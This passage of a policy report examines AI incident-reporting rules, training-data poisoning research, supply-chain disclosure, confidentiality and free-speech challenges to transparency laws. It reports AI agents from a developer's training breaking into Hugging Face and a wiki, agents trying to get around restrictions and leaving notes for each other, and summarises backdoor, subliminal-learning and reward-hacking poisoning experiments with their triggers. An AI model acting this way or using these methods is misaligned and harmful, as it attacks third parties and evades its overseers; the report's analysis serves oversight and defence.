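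| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The investigators saw few records from before 7 July |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI's openness gave California material for its lawsuit |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry |

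The recommendation on training and testing would change little by itself. California's reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the law covers unreleased models in principle, but its harm threshold excludes most events involving them. Adding near misses would make a larger difference, though they are also the hardest to define.

Under the EU's definition, almost any failure could be a near miss. Moran's bill counts only cases where a serious incident was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. If a model gave a user working instructions for making a pathogen, but the user turned out to be a novelist with no intention of using them, the company would have to report it, because only luck prevented an incident. If a filter had blocked the answer, no near-miss report would be due. The narrower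 definition means fewer reports, but also less evidence about safeguards that only just held.

### The risk of too many reports

Wider rules could bring officials more trivial reports than they can handle, which is the main practical objection to them. Suppose a training run has 10 million episodes and the model tries to get around a restriction in 1 of every 10,000, or 1,000 times in all. Read literally, Moran's bill could require a report on each attempt. If an official spent two hours on each report, one run would take them about a year.

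European officials have also worried about a flood of reports. Partly for this reason, their draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which follow different rules from frontier models, sets a high threshold for reporting violations of fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that this narrowness is a strength because the law deals with demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones.

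Reason Foundation also expects reports under the law to give policymakers the information they need to improve it. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a threshold that excluded the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year. As California officials interpreted the law in August, the attack will not appear even in the state's first annual summary of incidents.

Companies could report minor events in batches, so that only the more serious ones would need their own reports. The EU code already lets a company combine similar serious incidents in one report, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send anonymised totals. The 1,000 attempts in the example could become one entry in a quarterly report, with a count, a few typical cases and a note of any change since the last quarter.

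Deadlines could vary in the same way. Arnold and Llerena would require rapid reports of only the most severe incidents, and they would accept a simple notice first where a full report would get in the way of the response. This seems right, because the people who write the report are often the same people trying to stop the agents. California's four-item form would take them much less time than the EU's.

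### Fear of liability

A company's incident report can also be used as evidence against it, so its lawyers will want the company to write down as little as possible. Companies that have seen California use OpenAI's publications against OpenAI will be inclined to follow that advice.

Moran's bill would give companies that report incidents a strong safe harbour. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a lawsuit or prosecution against the company that filed it. Governments could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The company would still be liable for the incident if others could prove their case from independent evidence. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day.

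This would have changed little for Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself and had its own records. The wiki's moderators would have been worse off, because they had the pages but might not have been able to show who was responsible without OpenAI's help. A safe harbour is therefore most harmful to victims who know little about the incident.

The ban on using reports to regulate a company is harder to defend, because better rules are one of the main reasons to collect reports. The bill would still let agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, but the line between that and regulation is unclear. If a report showed that a developer ran no monitors on its tests, an official could presumably ask it to stop a dangerous test, but might not be able to cite the report in an order to monitor all future tests.

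Narrower protection is possible. Mondaq's *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD* describes a proposed US defence department programme under which nobody who reports in good faith would face action on a contract because of that report alone. Officials could still act on other evidence, but Mondaq warns that contractors may find the protection less reassuring than they hoped. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible when nobody knows how much protection companies need before they report candidly. A pilot could also withdraw the protection from a company that reports late, giving its lawyers a reason to want the report filed quickly.

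## What should be disclosed about data, computing power and other suppliers?

Frontier developers get data from websites, publishers and labelling firms, computing power from cloud companies, and software and sometimes whole models from other developers. A fault in any of these can end up in the finished model without the developer knowing. Hugging Face is part of this supply chain because AI companies download datasets and models from it.

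Copyright owners, labour groups and trade officials also want to know about these suppliers. Their needs overlap with those of people worried about safety, but a disclosure that suits one group may be nearly useless to another.

### What companies disclose now

Of the 100 questions in the latest transparency index, 34 concern this upstream supply chain. Twenty are about data, nine about computing power, and five about training methods, cost and how the company organises its staff. Wan and colleagues found that companies were more secretive about these subjects than about their models or how people use them, and that companies differed most from one another on these subjects.

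Disclosure varies with business model. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many upstream points on average as the other nine. Business customers probably ask about data before signing a contract, since they could face lawsuits over it. So companies can disclose these facts when customers insist, though these four also have less to hide from competitors than OpenAI or Google does.

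Letting people download a model doesn't reveal what went into it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered their main models for download but averaged 30 points on the whole index, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also offered theirs for download, averaged 81.

### Text from the web

Most pre-training data comes from websites that anyone can edit or set up. An attacker can use them to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

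In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

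Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of that data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same percentage for both, attacking the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The experiment used models far smaller than frontier models, and the backdoor made them write gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, and in a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. But they got a similar result when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

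The EU has the most detailed rule on training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the public summary that the AI Act requires. A company names the largest public datasets it used, describes its licensed data and user data in general terms, and lists the top 10% of the web domains it copied from, ranked by the amount of content. A newspaper can use the list to check whether the company copied its articles. The list is much less useful for finding poisoned data, because 250 poisoned documents would fit on one obscure blog, which would almost certainly be outside the top 10%.

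California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies of any size that offer generative AI to Californians. xAI has challenged the law in court. Each company must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers 12 items, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, when the company collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. Precise collection dates would help to trace tampering, but a company can probably comply by writing "2015 to the present".

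Even a complete list of documents would not make poisoned ones easy to find. Suppose a company has 10 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an auditor reads 100,000 at random. The auditor would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing a poisoned document.

Investigators need records that help them trace a problem after someone finds it. For each document, the company would keep the web address, the date it copied the page, and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If a website's owner discovered that someone had tampered with its pages between March and May, the company could look up whether it had copied them in those months and which models it had trained on them. The company would need these records for reputable sources too. Souly and colleagues cite research arguing that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

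Such a record would have billions of entries and be of little use to the public. A regulator could check that it exists by picking a few pages and asking the company to trace them. No current rule clearly requires a record this detailed.

### The people who write and label data

After pre-training, companies hire firms whose workers write example answers and rate the model's outputs. There is much less of this data than web text, but it strongly influences how the model behaves. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could get jobs with these contractors, although nobody has studied closely how practical that would be. A single worker can write several hundred examples in a month.

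Honest workers can also introduce faults. If they follow instructions to prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident when it is wrong. Workers who earn a few cents per answer may paste in text from a chatbot, in which case the developer would unknowingly train on the output of another company's model.

The transparency index has three questions on human-written data. For each of its five largest sources, a company should disclose where the data came from, what instructions the workers received, and their pay, location and legal protections. Pay and conditions matter mainly to workers and labour regulators. The instructions matter more for safety, because a reader could compare them with what the model does.

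For security, a developer should also be able to remove everything a particular worker contributed. That requires the labelling firm to attach a code to each worker's examples and keep a record of which code belongs to which worker. A developer could disclose that it has such a system without naming any workers.

Disclosure rules on labelling firms are weak. The state frontier laws do not require a developer to name its labelling firms. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of datasets, but a company might comply without naming the firm that employed the workers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two House committee chairmen are worried about a different issue, American labelling firms that supply data to Chinese developers. Requiring labelling firms to disclose their customers would address that worry, but it would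 do little to show whether the data was any good.

### Data that other models write

Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this text can pass on traits that are not visible in it, an effect called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell one model (the teacher) to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model (the student) on those lists, which never mention cats. The student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of the student's answers.

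Filters that search training data for harmful content can't catch traits that a teacher model passes to a student through lists of numbers, since the lists contain nothing harmful to find. The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, so it is useful to record which model wrote the data, what that model was built from and what instructions it had. A developer's own models are the biggest concern, because a company often builds several models from one base and uses some of them to write training data for others.

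The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this. In its experiments, full fine-tuning could also pass on a trait, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared later in training. Large developers that retrain the whole model may therefore face a smaller risk than the first experiments suggested.

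Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more dangerous. They told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

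They propose that the student cannot learn whether the name Michael or the number task goes with German, because the two always appear together in the poisoned lists. It links German mainly to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that number tasks alone do not go with German, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

They express this as a formula for the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

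*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*𝒸))

*n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*𝒸 is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the student's initial resistance, as though it had already seen *a* examples of the task and *c* examples of the trigger without the trait. As an illustration, the researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. These figures are close to the experimental results, but because the researchers chose the constants themselves, the match only suggests that the explanation could work.

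Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with a behaviour that matters more for safety. They trained a student model only on examples of a model cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that explicitly told it to make the grading script pass. Developers use such instructions to stop cheating from spreading into a model's ordinary behaviour. The student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions asked under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When cheating examples made up only 20% of the training set and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a normal safety test would have missed the problem.

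The experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, and did not cover pre-training. Clean data also does not always strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference, and other researchers found that it can weaken the effect. So the percentage of suspect data in a training set is a poor guide to the danger.

A data supplier may truthfully report that it trained a model on its dataset and found no problem, but the same dataset could still cause a problem in combination with others. The developer therefore needs to record which datasets it mixed in each training run and in what proportions, and to test the model trained on the mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing source labels from the training text, because a model can learn to treat such a label as a trigger. A company should keep its records of origin in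 a separate file that is not used in training.

The EU rule comes closest to what is needed. Its template requires companies that trained on AI-generated data to name the models on the market that produced it and to describe any others. AB 2013 requires only a statement on whether the developer used synthetic data.

### Products built on other companies' models

A company can also start from a finished model and adapt it. This has become common because Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI offer capable models that anyone can download.

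In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and built into other products without its origin being disclosed. Cursor, a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each.

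These figures came from document requests and briefings. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so financial records would have shown little. Without a disclosure rule, nobody can count the companies that download a model and run it on their own computers.

The committees' case on security is weaker than their case on how widespread the models are. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds their report vague about specific risks. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren points out that this is probably true of any AI system. The experiments on backdoors show that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain a hidden behaviour, but these results don't depend on the developer's nationality. The committees also acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers'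 data to China.

A more useful rule would require a company to disclose which base model its product uses, whatever country the model comes from, along with the exact version and a summary of changes to the model. If researchers found a backdoor in one version of Qwen or Meta's Llama, every business relying on that version could then find out that it was affected. Customers would benefit most, because they may not know that the product contains someone else's model.

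*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that officials have discussed making companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, to discourage that use without banning it. This might shift trade, but it has an obvious gap as a safety measure, since companies would not have to disclose their use of an American model with a serious flaw. The government might have to start by disclosing its own use, because one of its websites has used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

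EU rules already require companies to share some information with each other. Under the code of practice, a developer fills in a standard form covering each model's licence, design, training data, and use of computing power and energy. A business that builds on the model should normally receive the documentation it needs within 14 days of asking, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the developer must keep the form for ten years. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, which leaves out many of the smaller models that businesses download and adapt.

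### Computing power and cloud hosts

A frontier training run needs so many chips that it is hard to hide from whoever owns them. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large run, so reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of them. A cloud company that rents out that many chips knows who the customer is, when the run starts and how long it lasts, even if it knows nothing about the model.

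That knowledge could give governments early warning of a run and let them check a developer's claim that it stayed below the legal threshold. None of the three state laws requires developers to publish how much computing power they use. In the 2025 index, nine of the 13 companies named the provider of their computing power, which is more than usual for this part of the supply chain, but the provider's name does not reveal the size of a run.

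Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies follow rules like those requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Cloud companies would identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the computing threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

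The Biden administration adopted part of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large, potentially dangerous models. A year later, before the department had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

Customer checks returned in November 2026, but as a trade measure. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, and the Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the department now maintains the practice has been illegal since 2023.

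Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre will not provide the information, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.

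The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 chips. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers renting far too few chips to train a frontier model from scratch. But the rule depends on who owns the customer, regardless of what the customer is training. An American company could rent 100,000 chips without triggering it, and the US government would learn nothing about the run.

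The same system could be used for safety with a few changes. Cloud companies would check every customer above a much higher limit, whatever its nationality, and report the size and dates of the reservation. This would miss developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta. Those companies would have to report on themselves, though their electricity use could provide a rough check. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

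Cloud hosts are also a security risk because they may store the weights of an unreleased model. A government that knew which host held which model could warn the developer of a break-in there.

### Software components

Developers build their training systems from thousands of pieces of software, many of them written by volunteers. In 2024 an engineer investigating slow logins found that someone had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Organisations that kept a list of their software components could check within minutes whether they were affected, without having to search their computers.

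A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a piece of software. An AI version would add the models and datasets that went into a product, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for where models come from. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most software products to keep a component list from December 2027, but they won't have to publish it.

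A component list is useful only if the information behind each entry is reliable. DoorDash told the House committees that it checks the hashes of the model files it downloads and accepts only secure file formats, because some older formats can run hidden code when opened. These precautions are sensible, but a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the developer published it. The check cannot detect whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data.

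### Which supplier facts matter for safety?

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of fact would help to prevent or trace a catastrophe.

| Fact | Who could use it most | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size, dates and location of large training runs | Governments | High, as early warning and as a check on legal thresholds |
| Which models wrote the training data, and their base models | Developers, safety researchers | High, because filters cannot find the traits |
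| Address, date and hash of each training document | Developers' security staff, investigators | Fairly high, but only after someone has found a problem |
| Base model and version of a product | Business customers | Fairly high if the base model has a hidden flaw |
| Software components | Security staff, customers | Moderate |
| Instructions to data workers | Auditors, safety researchers | Moderate |
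| Largest websites and licensed sources | Copyright owners, academics | Low |
| Pay and conditions of data workers | Workers, labour regulators | Low, except where they affect quality |
| Energy, water and carbon | Local residents, environmental regulators | Low, though energy use can help to verify computing power |

By this measure, at least seven of the index's 34 upstream questions have little to do with catastrophic risk. They cover opt-outs from web copying, notice to users whose data the company trains on, payment for licensed data, energy, carbon, water and the cost of the model. These may be worth answering for other reasons. Authors have a legitimate claim to know that a company copied their books, and a town has one to know how much of its water a data centre uses.

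Existing laws on training data disclosure mostly serve aims other than safety. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the EU summary as a way to help enforce copyright and data protection law. AB 2013 is mainly about ownership and privacy. Neither should be counted as a safety measure just because it concerns training data.

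A company that can trace each document for security can also tell a publisher whether it copied a particular article. This is a good reason for a common record-keeping system, but a weaker one for a single law with a common disclosure. Copyright owners need a public list of the main sources. An unpublished record is enough for security investigators, but it must include the small sources too.

New data is much easier to trace to its source than old data. Software can save the web address and date when it copies a page, but records for data that a company collected ten years ago may not exist, and nobody can recreate them. There is precedent for making companies responsible for knowing what lies several steps up the supply chain, since US law already requires some manufacturers to trace certain minerals in their products. A rule could apply to data that developers collect after a set date,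 and require them to state how much of each model's training data is older.

Supplier disclosures are also less urgent than some others. The evidence on poisoning comes from experiments with models much smaller than frontier models, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face developed their behavior in OpenAI's own training. Among these disclosures, notice of large training runs and the names of the models that write training data should come first, because both are easy for developers to provide and hard for anyone else to find out.

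## Who should see each disclosure, and what may stay confidential?

The simplest way to choose who should see a disclosure is to ask what each recipient could do with it. For example, advance notice of a large training run would help governments but few customers, while the name of a product's base model would help customers but few governments. The table applies this question to seven kinds of disclosure.

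| Disclosure | Public | Government | Auditors | Other developers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Rough size, after a fixed delay | Size, dates and location, before the run | Computing records | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test results | Scores, thresholds and methods, by release | Everything, including worrying results during training | Everything, with the chance to repeat the tests | Warning of a danger they may soon face | Results that affect their use |
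| Safeguards | What kinds there are and how often they fail | Everything, including unfixed weaknesses | Everything, with the chance to attack them | Attacks that may work on their models too | Weaknesses they must guard against |
| Decisions to release or withhold | The decision, who made it and any objections | The same, with the full reasoning | Minutes and internal messages | The public version | The public version |
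| Internal use | A short summary, after a fixed delay | A full account every three months | Logs and interviews with staff | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incidents and near misses | A short notice soon, a full account later | A prompt report | Logs and interviews with staff | How the failure happened | Whether it affects them and what to do |
| Suppliers | Main data sources | Who hosts the weights | Records that trace each document | Sources that turn out to be poisoned | Base model and version |

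The public can compare what a company promised with what it did, choose another product and press legislators to act, but it can't stop a training run or repair a filter. So the most useful disclosures for the public are a company's decisions and the reasons behind them, and the address of a data centre is of very little use to it.

Government officials should hear first and in the most detail because they need time to act. They can investigate, and they can ask software makers to fix flaws before the release of a model that can find them. But a quarterly summary that would not change what an office does costs the company money and creates another copy of a secret for no benefit.

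Auditors need the raw material because their job is to check the company's account against it. Customers can respond to a notice by adding a filter, switching off a feature or changing models, but only if the notice names the version they use.

When developers learn of a weakness in another company's model, they can look for it in their own. If one company finds its test agents leaving notes for each other, the rest can search their own logs the same day. The table excludes developers from disclosures about a rival's training runs because they could use that news only to try to match the run. This sharing is narrower than the exchange between developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

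Some people who need to know fit none of these columns. For example, the volunteers who ran the German wiki were not OpenAI's customers, auditors or regulators. A company that finds its agents in somebody else's system should tell that system's owner first, whatever else the law requires.

### Reasons for secrecy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. The recipe for a training run clearly qualifies, but companies also make much broader claims. xAI argued that AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, would expose its trade secrets. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not described its own specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training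 data law*.

A company that wants to keep information confidential because it would help a rival should have to explain what the rival would learn and how the rival could use it. A new method of filtering pathogen data would probably justify confidentiality, but the date of a safety committee's vote would not.

A state may be able to publish even a valid trade secret. Oregon requires drug companies to report information about their products and can publish their trade secrets when it considers this in the public interest. PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn a ruling that upheld this law.

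The case for hiding details that help attackers is stronger, though it often weakens with time. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and an AI developer could similarly delay publishing a jailbreak that it can fix. But some jailbreaks have no known fix, and a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In those cases the public should learn that the weakness exists and how serious it is, but not how to exploit it.

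A disclosure may also speed up the race by showing rivals that a capability can be reached, even if it reveals nothing about how. Suppose a training method would cost a rival $100 million to try and would be worth $300 million if it worked. If the rival thinks the chance of success is 25%, the expected return is $75 million and it won't try. If a competitor's report raises that estimate to 80%, the expected return is $240 million and it will.

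Publishing such results at once could show rivals what a model can do, which is a good reason to delay publication. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report for the same reason. But that concern hardly justifies withholding the results from a government, which would not use a quarterly filing to build a rival model. The concern is also much weaker once the company releases the model, because rivals can then measure its abilities themselves. If the company never releases the model, the delay has to run from a fixed date, or the results could stay secret forever.

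Governments leak too, and the risk grows with the number of offices that hold a document. If each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak from five offices would be about 10%. The field is also small, so people who learn a company's secrets in one job may soon work for its competitor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, had 13 writers. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. Nobody suggests that any of them misused information, but an office that receives disclosures needs rules about what its staff may do after they leave.

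To reduce the risk of theft, developers should file less and let officials read the most sensitive documents at the developers' offices. The state laws already require only summaries of risk assessments, which would be worth far less to a thief than the material on the developers' own computers.

Fear of lawsuits is the weakest reason for secrecy, because the people a company has harmed need the information. A safe harbour like the one in Moran's bill limits how courts may use a report without keeping the report secret.

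### Redaction, delay and confidential filing

SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's law has the same rule.

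The duty to give reasons for redactions helps only if the reasons are specific. If a company writes "We removed two paragraphs on how our filter recognises the names of pathogens, because they would help someone avoid it", an expert can judge whether the cut was fair. "We removed commercially sensitive information" is too vague for that. Neither law sets up a routine review of redactions, so a company that cuts too much will probably face no consequences unless the Attorney General looks into it. A regulator could check a random sample each year against the originals, which companies already have to keep.

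Confidential filing suits information that officials need but that would be unsafe to make public. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of the risks of internal use, and whistleblower reports from its public records law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, exempts the first two. Its exemption refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422, an error that a court would probably overlook.

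These exemptions stop a journalist from obtaining a report through a records request, but the state can still share it. California can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office can also share internal-use summaries, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, the official who sues developers. Neither exemption stops someone who sues the company from asking it for its own copy.

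Delayed publication works for facts that are sensitive now but won't be later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could tell auditors and regulators first how an internal model relates to its public models, and tell everyone else shortly afterwards. The length of the delay should depend on what it protects. The size of a training run might stay secret for six months, while a jailbreak might stay secret until it is fixed.

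Totals can reveal a pattern without exposing any one company. California's anonymised yearly summaries will cover both incidents and whistleblower reports to the Attorney General. New York's summaries, which start in 2028, can include anything else its office considers relevant to safety, so they could also give totals on internal use.

Anonymity is hard to keep when so few companies qualify as large frontier developers. If a report stated that one developer's test agents had broken into another company, readers would know who the developer was. A state that wants to protect identities will have to describe incidents so vaguely that readers learn little. Totals are more useful for common events, such as agents' attempts to get round a restriction, than for rare, serious ones, which need separate accounts that name the company.

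### Sharing between developers

The main channel for sharing risk information between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement to exchange such information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories: vulnerabilities, threats (such as attackers and their methods), and "capabilities of concern" (abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks). The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that the system was in place. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in June that this private channel is in addition to what the Forum publishes on its website.

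The Forum wants legislators to keep this kind of sharing separate from the duty to report incidents to a government. In a May 2026 brief, it called them "distinct, complementary tools" and warned that confusing them could produce rules too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The distinction is sound, because engineers will tell other engineers about an embarrassing flaw more readily if regulators won't hear about it. But a private channel can't replace a public duty, because its members have little incentive to tell outsiders about a problem they all share.

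A disclosure also has to reach the right people. In July the company that most needed a warning was Hugging Face, which is not a frontier developer. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, does a little better, since both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it. The other signatories listed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and the leaders of six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, and neither are Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, although all three countries sent someone to the meeting.

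The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and to study a new mechanism for international cooperation. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The repository is the more concrete idea, since readers could compare companies without searching each one's system cards. The promise on warnings will have little effect until someone decides who must warn whom, about what and how fast.

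Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information with competitors. In the United States, competitors may not agree on prices or output, and regulators are suspicious when competitors exchange plans that would let them coordinate without a formal agreement. Sharing technical warnings is fairly safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and reporting a new jailbreak is similar. Sharing news of a dangerous new ability is riskier, because it gives competitors clues about what a company will sell and when. If two developers agreed to hold back their models until both had better safeguards, they would be taking a real legal risk, even if their motives were good.

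A neutral body could reduce the problem by removing names and dates before it passes a warning on. Congress could also write an exemption, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. The exemption would need to be narrow, because large companies could use safety as a pretext for slowing down a smaller rival.

### Can a state make a company speak?

In the United States the most serious legal threat to disclosure laws is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply, two of them named after Supreme Court cases:

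- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* is the most lenient. It allows requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

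The legal test a court applies often decides the case. xAI sued over AB 2013 as the law took effect, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models, and applied *Central Hudson*. He thought it was too early to tell whether the law demanded more than it needed to, and warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

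xAI appealed and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California's Attorney General replied that the law covers "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In support of the state, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that AI companies shouldn't be the ones "deciding what the public gets to know about them" (Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*). At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

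Supporters compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that food, drug and car companies all fought disclosure rules that now seem ordinary. They also cite researchers who found images of child sexual abuse in a widely used training dataset. That example supports letting outsiders inspect data more than it supports AB 2013, since a high-level summary would not have revealed the images.

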